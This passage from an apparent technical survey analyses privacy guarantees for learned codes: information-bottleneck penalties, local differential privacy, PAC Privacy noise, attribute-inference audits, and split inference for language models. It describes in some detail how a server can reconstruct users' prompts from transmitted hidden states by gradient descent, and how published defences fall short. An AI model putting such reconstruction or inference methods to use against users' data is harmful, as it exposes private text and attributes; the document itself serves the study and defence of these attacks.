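The gender results are hard to interpret because about 80% of the speakers are male, so always guessing "male" would beat most of them. An accuracy of 67.5% could come from an attacker who is right for 67.5% of men and 67.5% of women, and so has learned a good deal from the code, or from one who ignores the code and guesses "male" at random 79% of the time. Balanced accuracy would distinguish them, but the paper reports plain accuracy. For age and accent, even the neural network attacker did worse than a constant guess at every weight, and raising the weight made little difference to its accuracy.

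The study's second method has a "causal bottleneck", which is not an information bottleneck because nothing penalises I(X;Z). It splits the code into two parts. One part is trained on labels to predict gender, age and accent. The other is trained to recognise the speaker, and training against simulated attackers is meant to remove those attributes from it. Another penalty reduces the covariance between the parts, but covariance measures only linear dependence. The speaker part could barely recognise speakers, with an AUC between 0.39 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. A linear attacker predicted gender from it with 58% to 70% accuracy, which is as hard to interpret as before.

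### Images meant for a single classifier

Another way to avoid listing private attributes is to name the one model that may use the data. In *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) convert an image into a new one that a chosen classifier can still recognise but other classifiers, ideally, cannot. They are concerned that a company might receive a photograph for one purpose and run a different model on it.

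The encoder produces a Gaussian code with 512 coordinates, and a decoder turns a sample of it into an image. The chosen classifier, which stays fixed, labels this image, and its prediction error trains the encoder and decoder. The loss also includes the usual divergence penalty, with a weight of 0.01 in the basic version, but no reward for resembling the original photograph. After an initial phase, the method switches off coordinates that have a low divergence and little effect on the prediction error.

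Guo and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and four existing classifiers. Each took a turn as the chosen one:

| Chosen classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on converted images | Highest accuracy of another classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.6% | 67.9% | 1.0% |
| ResNet152 | 85.5% | 70.1% | 1.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 83.6% | 68.6% | 1.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 88.3% | 72.2% | 1.0% |

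Random guessing is right 1% of the time, so the other classifiers had become useless. Their average accuracy was already between 1.1% and 1.2% without switching off coordinates, so that step was not the cause. For ResNet152, the full method mainly raised the chosen classifier's accuracy, from 67.4% to 70.1%.

Despite these numbers, the images still leak much of the class information. All four classifiers predict the same 100 classes, and the chosen one is correct about 70% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the images made for ConvNeXt-V2 must contain at least 3.9 of the 6.6 bits that identify the class. The other classifiers cannot use this information because the images look nothing like the ones they were trained on.

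An attacker could instead train a new classifier on converted images with known labels, as the usual attribute inference attack does. Guo and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model. They acknowledge that it might recover some of the lost accuracy, and they describe their defence as empirical, with no formal guarantee of privacy.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10 shows how much information an existing classifier can miss. Accuracy on the chosen task, telling living things from objects, was 96.75%. The accuracy of an existing ten-class classifier fell from 76.2% to 17.6% on the converted images. Six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles, so an attacker could run the living-or-object classifier, answer "cat" for every living thing and "ship" for everything else, and be right about 19% of the time.

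## What the penalty guarantees and what has to be measured

The bottleneck penalty limits the average leakage across people, and only if the app releases codes the way the calculation assumes. A designer also needs to know how exposed individuals are, whether the app meets those assumptions, and what an attack on the finished codes can reveal.

### Two codes with the same leakage

Suppose half of an app's users have an illness. A "lottery" encoder sends each person's true status with 1% probability and a blank otherwise. A "noisy" encoder always sends "ill" or "healthy", but is right only 55.9% of the time. Each code contains 0.01 bits of information about the illness and nothing else about the input, so I(X;Z) and I(S;Z) are the same for both encoders.

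With a million users, the lottery code reveals the status of about 10,000 people with certainty, and the attacker knows which people they are. With the noisy code, the attacker is never more than 55.9% sure about anyone. But the noisy code looks worse on average accuracy, because the attacker guesses correctly 55.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the lottery code.

Which code does more harm depends on what the attacker wants. An insurer that rejects only people it knows to be ill would reject about 5,000 under the lottery code and nobody under the noisy one. An advertiser that profits from slightly better guesses would prefer the noisy code. Someone who only wants to estimate what share of users are ill learns about the same from either. With 10,000 codes, the standard error is 5 percentage points for the lottery code and 4 for the noisy one.

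A limit on leakage restricts how many people an attacker can be sure about. For a balanced yes-or-no attribute, if the leakage is 0.01 bits, an attacker can be certain about at most 1% of people, or 90% confident about at most 1.9%. The limit does not protect any particular person from being among them.

The designer can sometimes find the exposed people by looking at the penalty for each photograph instead of the average. Suppose the lottery always picks the same 1% of photographs, perhaps those with unusual lighting. Each of these photographs has a divergence of 7.6 bits from the actual distribution of codes, while each of the others has 0.014 bits. But if the encoder draws the lottery afresh for everyone, each person's divergence is 0.01 bits, and the designer can't use this check to find who is exposed.

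### Conditions for the bound to hold in use

The bound applies to the noisy sample z, not the mean μ. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 0.1 for people with the illness and −0.1 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1. Its penalty is 0.007 bits. An attacker who sees the sample can tell whether someone has the illness 54% of the time, while one who sees the mean is always right. A developer might still turn the noise off after training because the noise makes the task decoder's predictions less stable. The calculated penalty would stay the same, but it would no longer limit how much the representation leaks about the illness.

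The noise also loses its effect if the app encodes the same photograph repeatedly, since an attacker can average the codes. If a coordinate consists of Gaussian signal and noise with equal variance, n codes together contain ½ log₂(1 + n) bits about the signal. The last column of the table shows the coordinate from the illness example:

| Codes of the same photograph | Bits about the signal, equal signal and noise | Attacker's accuracy on the illness |
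|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 62% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 84% |

The app can prevent this by storing each code and resending it when it processes the same photograph. But a new photograph of the same person needs a new code, which may again contain information about the illness. The designer therefore has to limit the number of codes per person or choose a smaller limit for each code.

The designer must also measure the average divergence on the people who will use the app. Suppose it is 0.1 bits for most users but 3 bits for a group that was missing from the training set and makes up 2% of users. The overall average is only 0.16 bits, yet the small group's codes could completely reveal any yes-or-no attribute. The bound holds for whichever population the designer averages over, so averaging over each group separately gives a limit for each one.

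An ordinary encoder has no upper limit on the size of μ, so even a large sample can miss a few photographs with a very high penalty. If the designer restricts every mean to between −1 and 1 and fixes every standard deviation at 1, the penalty is at most 0.72 bits per coordinate for any input. With ten coordinates and 10,000 randomly chosen photographs, the true average penalty is at most 0.11 bits above the measured average, with 99% confidence.

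### Local differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds in every case, not just on average. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) uses its standard form, which protects the records in a training set. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy.

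Local differential privacy applies the same idea to a single person's input. With δ = 0, it requires

P(z|x) ≤ e^ε P(z|x′)

for every code z and every pair of inputs x and x′. The noisy encoder satisfies this with ε = 0.24, because "ill" is 1.27 times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one. The lottery encoder fails for every ε, because a healthy person never receives the code "ill". It satisfies the version with a failure probability, at ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, and there δ is exactly the chance that a person's status gets out.

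By Bayes' rule, a code that satisfies the condition with δ = 0 changes the attacker's odds on any yes-or-no attribute by a factor of at most e^ε. This holds for every person and code value, and the definition does not involve the population. The best success rate at guessing any attribute also grows by a factor of at most e^ε, which is a gain of at most 1.44ε bits in the measure of Stadler and colleagues. The condition also limits the mutual information I(X;Z), which is at most ½ε² nats when the data consist of one person's input, according to a result that *PAC Privacy* cites.

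The reverse does not hold, because the lottery's code has no finite ε, however small the lottery's probability. Zhu and colleagues compare local differential privacy with a condition that requires the mutual information to stay below a limit for every possible distribution of the secret. This would cover users unlike those in the training set, but the lottery code still meets the condition because it contains at most 0.01 bits about the illness in any population.

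A VIB code has Gaussian noise, so it needs a positive δ. In the illness example, the ratio of the two groups' probability densities exceeds e only when z is above 5 or below −5, depending on which group's density is the numerator. This happens about once in two million codes, so the coordinate satisfies the condition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0000005. The calculation works only because the means stay within ±0.1. An ordinary VIB encoder does not bound its means, even when β is raised.

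Local differential privacy reduces task accuracy because it protects the task attribute as well. If half of people smile, a smile detector can be right at most 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3. An accuracy of 99% requires ε to be at least 4.6, which allows a code to change the odds on any other attribute by a factor of up to 99. Like the ceiling I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z), the definition does not separate useful information from the rest. Releasing repeated codes for the same person weakens the guarantee further, because their ε values add up.

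### Certifying a limit by adding noise

*PAC Privacy* provides a way to limit mutual information without changing how the encoder is trained. It treats the encoder as a black box:

1. The designer runs a deterministic encoder on many inputs drawn from the population.
2. From the resulting codes, the designer measures how much they vary in each direction.
3. The system adds Gaussian noise to every code it releases, with more noise in directions where codes vary more.

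If the codes have variance λᵢ in direction i and the noise has variance νᵢ, then in nats

I(X;Z) ≤ ½ Σ ln(1 + λᵢ/νᵢ)

Each term is the capacity of one Gaussian coordinate. To stay below a limit of B nats, Zhu and colleagues set the noise variance νᵢ to √λᵢ × Σⱼ √λⱼ / (2B). For a code with standard deviations of 3 and 1 in its two directions and a limit of 0.5 nats, the noise variances are 12 and 4. The bound is then 0.39 nats (0.56 bits), so the formula adds somewhat more noise than necessary. Directions in which the codes never vary need no noise, so the total noise does not have to grow with the code's dimension.

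The certificate requires that the codes have bounded length and that the designer can draw independent samples from the real population. With a finite number of samples, the limit holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%, and the noise must include a safety margin to cover the estimation error. *PAC Privacy* states that the method does not apply when nobody can sample from or simulate the source of the data.

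The certified limit is still an average over people. Suppose a coordinate is 10 for 1% of people and 0 for everyone else. Its variance is 0.99, so a limit of 0.5 nats requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1. The 1% are then about ten standard deviations from everyone else and easy to recognise. The limit still holds, because revealing who belongs to the 1% leaks only 0.08 bits per person on average.

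Calibrating noise to typical data can greatly reduce the amount needed. To protect which CIFAR-10 images had contributed to an average image, *PAC Privacy* needed noise of magnitude 0.28, compared with 17.7 for a worst-case guarantee at the same limit on mutual information. In another experiment, it added noise to the weights of a small network for handwritten digits, and accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.5%. But the limit in that experiment was 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit. An attacker guessing whether a given image was in a training set drawn with even odds could therefore be right every time without violating the limit. If the attacker's prior success rate is 1%, the same limit keeps the success rate below about 36%.

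Zhu and colleagues tested their adaptive noise on long series of releases. They trained 128 models on different halves of the data and secretly chose one to answer queries. The more the models agree on an answer, the less noise it needs. On CIFAR-10, the answers were 87.79% accurate with a limit of 2⁻³² nats per answer. After a million answers, an attacker can correctly determine whether an image was in the training set at most 51.08% of the time. With 2⁻¹⁶ nats per answer, that bound would be 76.9% after 10,000 answers, and there would be no guarantee after a million.

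*SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies the same adaptive noise to database queries, and *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) extends the approach to generated text. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) sets a minimum for the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the input. This is equivalent to limiting mutual information, since the remaining uncertainty and the mutual information add up to the input's entropy.

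A useful encoder has to give different codes to smiling and unsmiling faces, so its codes for different people's photographs cannot agree the way the 128 models of Zhu and colleagues do. The small loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore does not predict how well a smile detector would work with certified noise.

### Auditing a finished encoder

A bound on leakage may be too loose to be useful, so designers also test their codes by trying to infer the private attributes from them. The models used for these attacks should be trained from scratch after the encoder is final, since the encoder may have learned to defeat only the simulated attacker used in its training.

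The auditor should try several kinds of classifier as attackers, such as linear models, decision trees and neural networks, and report the accuracy of the best one. To keep luck from inflating the result, the auditor should pick the best attacker using data from one group of people and score it on data from another. The auditor can also repeat the attack with a quarter, half and all of the labelled examples. If accuracy is still rising when all the examples are used, an attacker with more data would probably do better.

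Comparing an attacker who has the code and the task attribute U with one who has only U isolates the encoder's contribution. On CelebA, an attacker who knows whether a person is smiling can tell whether the mouth is open with 77.5% accuracy. Suppose an audit finds 79% for an attacker who has the code and the true smile label. The code then adds only 1.5 percentage points, although the leak would look serious compared with always guessing the most common value, which is right 50.8% of the time. Stadler and colleagues define this gain for the best possible attackers, which an audit can only approximate with trained ones.

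The user is still exposed to the full 79%, so an auditor should also report the comparison with ordinary guessing. That comparison is useful for deciding whether to offer the service at all, while the comparison with U is for checking whether the encoder reveals more than it should.

An audit that measures only average accuracy can miss rare disclosures. The lottery code raises the attacker's accuracy from 50% to 50.5%, and an audit needs about 40,000 test subjects before this difference reaches two standard errors. If the auditor looks only at the attacker's most confident predictions, 4,000 subjects are plenty, because the code will reveal the true status of about 40 of them and the attacker will be right about all 40.

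A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when it is carefully designed, because it shows only that particular classifiers, given a particular number of examples, did not find a particular attribute. Jayaraman and Evans found that, for models trained with differential privacy, the settings that preserved acceptable accuracy gave essentially meaningless guarantees, yet the membership and attribute inference attacks they tried revealed fairly little. The true risk lies between the leakage those attacks measured and the limit the guarantees set, a range that better attacks can narrow from below and tighter proofs from above.

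Estimating I(S;Z) directly does not avoid the problem. Neural estimators based on lower bounds can miss leakage, and simple counting can overstate it. Suppose an auditor divides each of 64 coordinates into only two ranges and counts how often each combination occurs with each value of S. There are 2⁶⁴ combinations, so nearly every one of 200,000 photographs may have a combination to itself. The auditor would then conclude that the code reveals S completely, even if the code were pure noise. *PAC Privacy* rejects heuristic estimates of mutual information as a basis for rigorous guarantees because they lack a high-confidence bound.

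### An audit of compressed codes

The tests in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, by Jeremy Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, show how much the interpretation of an audit depends on how the audit is designed. The data's owner keeps the encoder, which reduces each record to a few coordinates, only two for handwritten digits. The encoder is deterministic and has no penalty on mutual information. For classification, the training objective rewards correct predictions and similar encodings for records in the same class.

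Samuelson proves that if the inputs fill an open region, a continuous encoder with fewer output coordinates than input coordinates must give some different inputs the same code, so nobody can invert it exactly. This does not limit attribute inference, because an encoder that copied a person's age into the code and dropped everything else could not be inverted either. The result also does not show that real records share codes, since two 32-bit numbers are enough to give each of the 70,000 images in MNIST its own code.

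The attribute tests cover eight datasets. For each, the paper reports an attacker's gain in accuracy over a baseline that ignores the code. A permutation test then shuffles the labels many times to find out how often chance alone would produce an equal gain. Five of the datasets had no suitable private attribute, so the study constructed one:

| Data | Private attribute | Gain over baseline, percentage points | p-value |
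|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | odd digit (constructed) | 35.4 | 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | upper-body garment (constructed) | 39.7 | 0.001 |
| YearPredictionMSD songs | timbre value at or above the median (constructed) | 9.4 | 0.063 |
| E2006 company filings | payment volatility at or above the median (constructed) | 0.0 | 1.000 |
| CBIS-DDSM mammograms | image from the "mass" group (constructed) | −0.6 | 0.663 |
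| Ames house prices | already in the data | −1.1 | 0.938 |
| Home Credit loans | already in the data | 0.0 | 1.000 |
| Credit card defaults | already in the data | −0.2 | 0.999 |

The two large gains are fundamental leakage. Anyone who knows the digit knows whether it is odd, and the type of clothing determines whether it is an upper-body garment. An attacker who already has the task label learns nothing more about these attributes from the code, so these tests mainly confirm that the code works for its task.

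They also show that the attacker was weak. Always answering "odd" is right 50.8% of the time on MNIST, so the attacker reached about 86%. In the same paper, a simple classifier identified the digits from two-coordinate codes with 98.6% accuracy. An attacker could run that classifier, check whether its answer is odd, and be right at least 98.6% of the time. This attack needs no private labels, although Samuelson assumes that an attacker must first link codes to labels from elsewhere.

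The reconstruction test on MNIST has the same weakness. A trained decoder did no better than a baseline that always predicts the average of all images. An attacker who identified the digit and predicted that digit's average image would have a smaller squared error, so the codes clearly allow some approximate reconstruction that the decoder did not find.

The paper also reports that attackers gained significantly on five of the eight datasets under differential privacy and on two under its own method. But differential privacy in this study limits the influence of training records, and the paper acknowledges that this does not necessarily hide attributes that a useful model relies on. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how either method protects a user's input.

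The other six results do not establish safety. For the songs, a gain of 9.4 percentage points had a p-value of 0.063, which suggests that chance alone often produced gains of around 6 points. A test this noisy would usually miss a real gain of 5 points, and using more of the dataset's roughly 515,000 songs would reduce the noise. On Home Credit the gain was exactly zero, which is what an attacker gets by always giving the most common answer. The code may still change the probabilities without pushing any of them past 50%, and log loss or AUC could reveal such changes.

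Samuelson recommends testing before deployment for sensitive attributes that correlate strongly with the task. Such tests would mostly find fundamental leakage. An auditor looking for redundant information should also test for attributes that the task hardly explains, such as a person's identity in the codes of a gender classifier.

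## Text embeddings and language models split between device and server

Split inference also works for large language models. The user's device runs the first few layers and sends the results to a server, which runs most of the rest. These results are the code Z, and they contain a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token of the text. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a working system for a 32-layer model. The device runs the first two and last two layers, so the server never receives the text or the answer in words. For each token, the device sends 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, about 8 kilobytes, although 15 bits would be enough to identify the token.

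Text also leaves devices as embeddings, which search engines and classifiers use in place of the words. An embedding can be one vector for the whole text or one vector per token.

### Recovering the text and inferring an attribute

Most research on these codes studies reconstruction, in which the attacker tries to recover the text itself. An attacker who succeeds can infer anything from the text that any other reader could. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) presents a defence against such inference, in which a language model reads a person's writing and guesses their age, location and gender.

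But an attacker can infer attributes without recovering the text. Suppose a code is a single bit that records whether the writer of a medical question is pregnant. Because the code has only two possible values, seeing it can at most double the attacker's chance of guessing the exact question, say from one in a billion to two in a billion, but it reveals with certainty whether the writer is pregnant.

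The same problem affects larger codes. By Zheng and Li's formula, if a code carries 50 bits of information about one of 2⁵⁰⁰ equally likely texts, the text can be recovered exactly at most about 10% of the time. Those 50 bits could still reveal the answers to 50 independent yes-or-no questions about the writer. Preventing attribute inference therefore requires a far lower limit on information than preventing reconstruction alone.

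*PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of attack on a system that adds noise to hidden states while a server adapts a model to a user's data. It reports that attribute attacks on financial news sentences succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with about 50% under another defence. These rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the attribute had two values, an attacker who was right 10% of the time could reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time.

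### How much of a prompt the server can recover

In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured reconstruction on ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The device ran the first five blocks of layers. The prompts were general questions, averaging 36 tokens, and medical consultations, averaging 112.

The attack starts with random token embeddings and runs them through a copy of the device's layers. It adjusts them by gradient descent until the resulting hidden states match the ones the device sent, then replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary. When no defence was used, the attack recovered 92.1% to 99.9% of the prompt's tokens, depending on the model and dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it took about seven minutes per prompt on one graphics card.

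Fan and colleagues cite a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states. A split model that is deterministic and does not round its hidden states therefore removes no information about the prompt, however many layers the device runs.

Cunningham reports that an attacker recovered a smaller share of tokens, about 59% with two layers on the device and 35% with eight, but this attacker did not have the weights of the device's layers. Cunningham acknowledges that this assumption fails for a public model, whose weights the server can download, unless the user modifies those layers.

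Fan and colleagues then tried three defences. One adds Gaussian noise to the hidden states. Another, sparsification, sets the smallest values to zero. Their own method, PriPert, also sets values to zero, but selects them to disrupt reconstruction. The table gives results for the smallest Qwen3 model on general questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 4.

| Defence | Prompt tokens recovered | Answer quality |
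|---|---|---|
| Noise level 0.0001 | 98.5% | 3.16 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 86.8% | 2.64 |
| Noise level 1 | 2.9% | 0.54 |
| Sparsification, 50% of values | 85.5% | 2.36 |
| Sparsification, 90% of values | 22.6% | 1.62 |
| PriPert, 50% of values | 30.7% | 2.92 |
| PriPert, 90% of values | 2.4% | 2.34 |

Noise strong enough to hide the prompt also made the answers useless. The largest Qwen3 model leaked even more at noise level 0.1, where the attack recovered 92% of the tokens in general questions and 96% in medical ones.

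PriPert has the best results, but they may overstate its protection. Fan and colleagues argue that the deleted values do not affect their attack because it compares hidden states by the angle between them. But that angle also depends on the length of the candidate's hidden-state vector, which includes the coordinates that PriPert deleted, so even the true prompt does not match perfectly. An attacker who compared only the surviving coordinates would get an exact match for the true prompt.

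### A bottleneck between the device and the server

Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, apply the bottleneck penalty to this problem. In their defence, ADMI, the device runs the first four and last four layers of the model. A VIB module processes the hidden states before they leave the device:

1. The first layers turn the text X into token embeddings E and then into hidden states H.
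2. The module's encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation from H and draws a noisy code Z.
3. A small decoder expands Z into H′, which has the same size as H. The device sends H′.
4. The server runs the middle layers on H′ and returns their output T to the device.

An attacker at the server sees H′ and T. The paper limits what they reveal with a chain of inequalities:

I(X;H′,T) = I(X;H′) ≤ I(E;H′) ≤ I(H;Z) ≤ average divergence

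The first step holds because the server computes T from H′, so T adds no information. The next two follow from the data-processing inequality, because each quantity in the chain E → H → Z → H′ depends on the text only through the one before it. The last step is the usual VIB bound. Any reconstruction of the text uses only H′ and T, so the information it contains about the text is at most the average divergence.

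The same ceiling applies to any private attribute of the writer, but Gu and colleagues do not report the ceiling's value. Their formula sums over the coordinates of a single vector, so for a text with many tokens, the ceiling has to include the divergence of every token's vector.

The training loss combines the task error, the divergence and a term that makes the device's last layers differ from the published model. The paper lists weights from 1 to 50 for the third term but none for the divergence. For comparison, it tests an earlier bottleneck defence, MID, which does not alter the last layers in this way. MID's penalty weights ranged from 0.000001 to 0.01, with 0.0001 in the main results.

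The main attack, PIDI, tries to recover both the prompt and the answer. A simpler attack feeds the server's output T into the published version of the last layers and reads off the answer. The table shows results without a defence and with ADMI. Answer quality and recovery are both scored from 0 to 1 for overlap with a reference text, using different formulas.

| Model and questions | Answer quality | Prompt recovery, PIDI | Answer recovery, PIDI | Answer recovery, simpler attack |
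|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, finance | 0.527 → 0.515 | 0.873 → 0.012 | 0.893 → 0.017 | 0.836 → 0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, medical | 0.176 → 0.173 | 0.951 → 0.024 | 0.851 → 0.124 | 0.471 → 0.348 |
| Llama3.2-3B, general | 0.220 → 0.155 | 0.857 → 0.020 | 0.895 → 0.002 | 0.646 → 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 0.183 → 0.163 | 0.996 → 0.051 | 0.975 → 0.489 | 0.807 → 0.757 |

Any loss in answer quality was small on finance and medical questions, but Llama3.2-3B lost 30% of its score on general questions. Llama3-8B's scores on medical and general questions rose. ADMI also slowed text generation by 18% to 25%.

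The last column matters because an attacker can try both methods and use whichever works better. With Qwen2.5-7B, the simpler attack recovered most of the answers' wording despite the defence. The gap between the two attacks is even larger with MID. For Llama3-8B on finance questions, answer recovery was 0.033 with PIDI and 0.800 with the simpler attack. The server had only H′, so H′ must still have contained a lot of information about the text. Poor recovery of the prompt is therefore not evidence that I(X;Z) is low.

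Gu and colleagues did not test attribute inference. Their closest test scored how well an attacker recovered names and other specific terms. On medical questions with Llama3.2-3B, ADMI reduced the attacker's score from 0.771 to 0.057, about the same as for random text. But an attacker who cannot name the drug in a question may still infer that the question is about diabetes.

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* also tests only reconstruction. It combines its narrow layer with adversarial training against a network that tries to identify each token. On medical text with LLaMA-2-7B and 256 coordinates per token, a fresh attacker's token accuracy fell from 88.7% to 53.7% at a medium privacy weight. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 25.9 to 60.1.

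At the highest weight, attackers still recovered 88% to 99% of common tokens, which were mostly function words and punctuation, but only 54% to 58% of other tokens. The paper presents this as a success because the rarer tokens include diagnoses and names. The result is less reassuring for attribute inference, because how someone uses function words and punctuation can help identify them as the author.

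The paper's method replaces the hidden state instead of adding a learned correction to it, because a small deterministic correction is usually reversible and so removes no information. In the paper's experiments, such corrections reduced the accuracy of the attacker used in training to about 50%, but a new attacker recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

### Noise that depends on the text

*Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (El Zein and Henderson, 2026) presents NVDP, a method for protecting texts that their owner shares as embeddings, with one vector per token. NVDP adds a layer to the language model BERT that outputs a mean, a variance and a number that controls the token's weight for each token. It draws a noisy vector for each token, then randomly divides a total weight of 1 among the vectors. It shares only these weighted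 vectors.

The amount of noise therefore depends on the text. Training balances the task error against two penalties, one for information in the vectors and one for information in the weights. The penalty on the weights can reduce a token's weight to zero, which removes the token from the code. El Zein and Henderson also delete a connection that normally carries the original embedding past this part of the network, because the embedding would bypass the noise.

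They measure privacy by how different the codes of two texts are. If P and P′ are the code distributions for the two texts, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D(P ‖ P′) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[(P(z)/P′(z))^(α − 1)]

where the average is over codes z drawn from P. As α approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and larger values give more weight to the most revealing codes. The paper uses α = 1.1, so its measure is close to an average. For two vectors with the same fixed Gaussian noise, the formula reduces to α‖μ − μ′‖²/(2σ²). For NVDP, it adds up a term for each token's vector and further terms for the weights.

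El Zein and Henderson compare NVDP with three simpler methods. Two of them share one vector per text, with noise that is the same for every text. The noise level is either fixed at 0.55 or learned separately for each coordinate. The third applies ordinary VIB to each token. Each cell below gives task accuracy and then the largest divergence between any two test texts, in nats:

| Method | Paraphrases (MRPC) | Entailment (RTE) | Film reviews (SST-2) |
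|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.2% | 65.9% | 92.9% |
| Fixed noise | 82.4%, 2.98 | 66.9%, 2.71 | 91.3%, 2.30 |
| Learned noise | 82.2%, 2.14 | 65.1%, 2.21 | 91.2%, 2.28 |
| VIB per token | 81.1%, 1.20 | 64.1%, 1.94 | 92.3%, 0.37 |
| NVDP | 83.0%, 0.34 | 64.8%, 1.66 | 91.7%, 0.19 |

NVDP has the lowest divergence in all three columns, and its accuracy is close to the unprotected model's. However, the comparison favours the variational methods, because they were tested with several penalty weights while fixed noise was tested at only one level.

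The divergences also cannot describe the complete codes. The film review task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, which are about equally common. A classifier that does this from noisy codes with 91.7% accuracy must answer "positive" about 83 percentage points more often for positive reviews than for negative ones, so the probability of that answer must differ by at least as much between some pair of reviews. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence between their codes is then at least 2 × 0.83² = 1.4 nats, but the reported maximum is 0.19. The published figures may be averages over tokens or coordinates instead of totals.

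The paper also converts the divergences into a privacy budget ε, using a Bayesian variant of differential privacy with a failure probability of 0.00001. For NVDP on the paraphrase task, ε is 10.70. Per-token VIB has an ε of 10.46 on the same task even when its codes have zero divergence and are useless. That value is almost exactly ln(100,000)/1.1, which suggests that the budget mostly reflects the chosen failure probability and order. An ε of 10.7 would allow a code to change an attacker's odds by a factor of about 44,000.

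Local differential privacy requires its limit to hold for every possible pair of inputs, while these figures cover only pairs in the test set. El Zein and Henderson ran no attacks, so their results don't show how well anyone could recover the texts or infer attributes from the codes.

### Information adds up over tokens

A single vector for a whole text can also leak information about that text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites attacks that reconstruct text from such vectors, and work by Song and Raghunathan on inferring sensitive attributes from them. But a hidden state per token gives the attacker more data, and the amount grows with the length of the text.

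A limit on each token's code can therefore be weak protection for a long prompt. Suppose the private attribute is the writer's sex, with both values equally likely, and one coordinate of every hidden state has a mean of 0.05 for women and −0.05 for men, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A language model could produce this pattern because each hidden state can depend on all the text before it. The coordinate's VIB penalty is only 0.0018 bits per token.

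The attacker averages the coordinate over all tokens and guesses "woman" if the result is positive. One of the attribute attacks that Liu and colleagues test also starts by averaging the hidden states. Averaging over n tokens reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √n but leaves the mean unchanged:

| Tokens in the prompt | Total penalty in bits | Limit on accuracy (Fano) | Accuracy of this attack |
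|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0018 | 53% | 52% |
| 36 | 0.065 | 65% | 62% |
| 112 | 0.20 | 76% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1.80 | 100% | 94% |

The middle rows match the average prompt lengths in Fan and colleagues' two datasets. During a conversation, the device also sends a hidden state for almost every token of the answer, so the total keeps growing after the user stops typing.

The sum of the penalties is a valid upper bound on the information the codes contain about the whole prompt, because the noise is independent across tokens. The sum of the information about each token separately is not an upper bound in general, although *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* claims it is. For example, suppose two yes-or-no answers are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. A code that shows only whether they match contains one bit of information about the pair but none about either answer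 alone.

A designer should therefore set the limit for the whole text. A 1,000-token prompt would have the same ceiling as the single token in the table only if the penalty averaged 0.0000018 bits per token.
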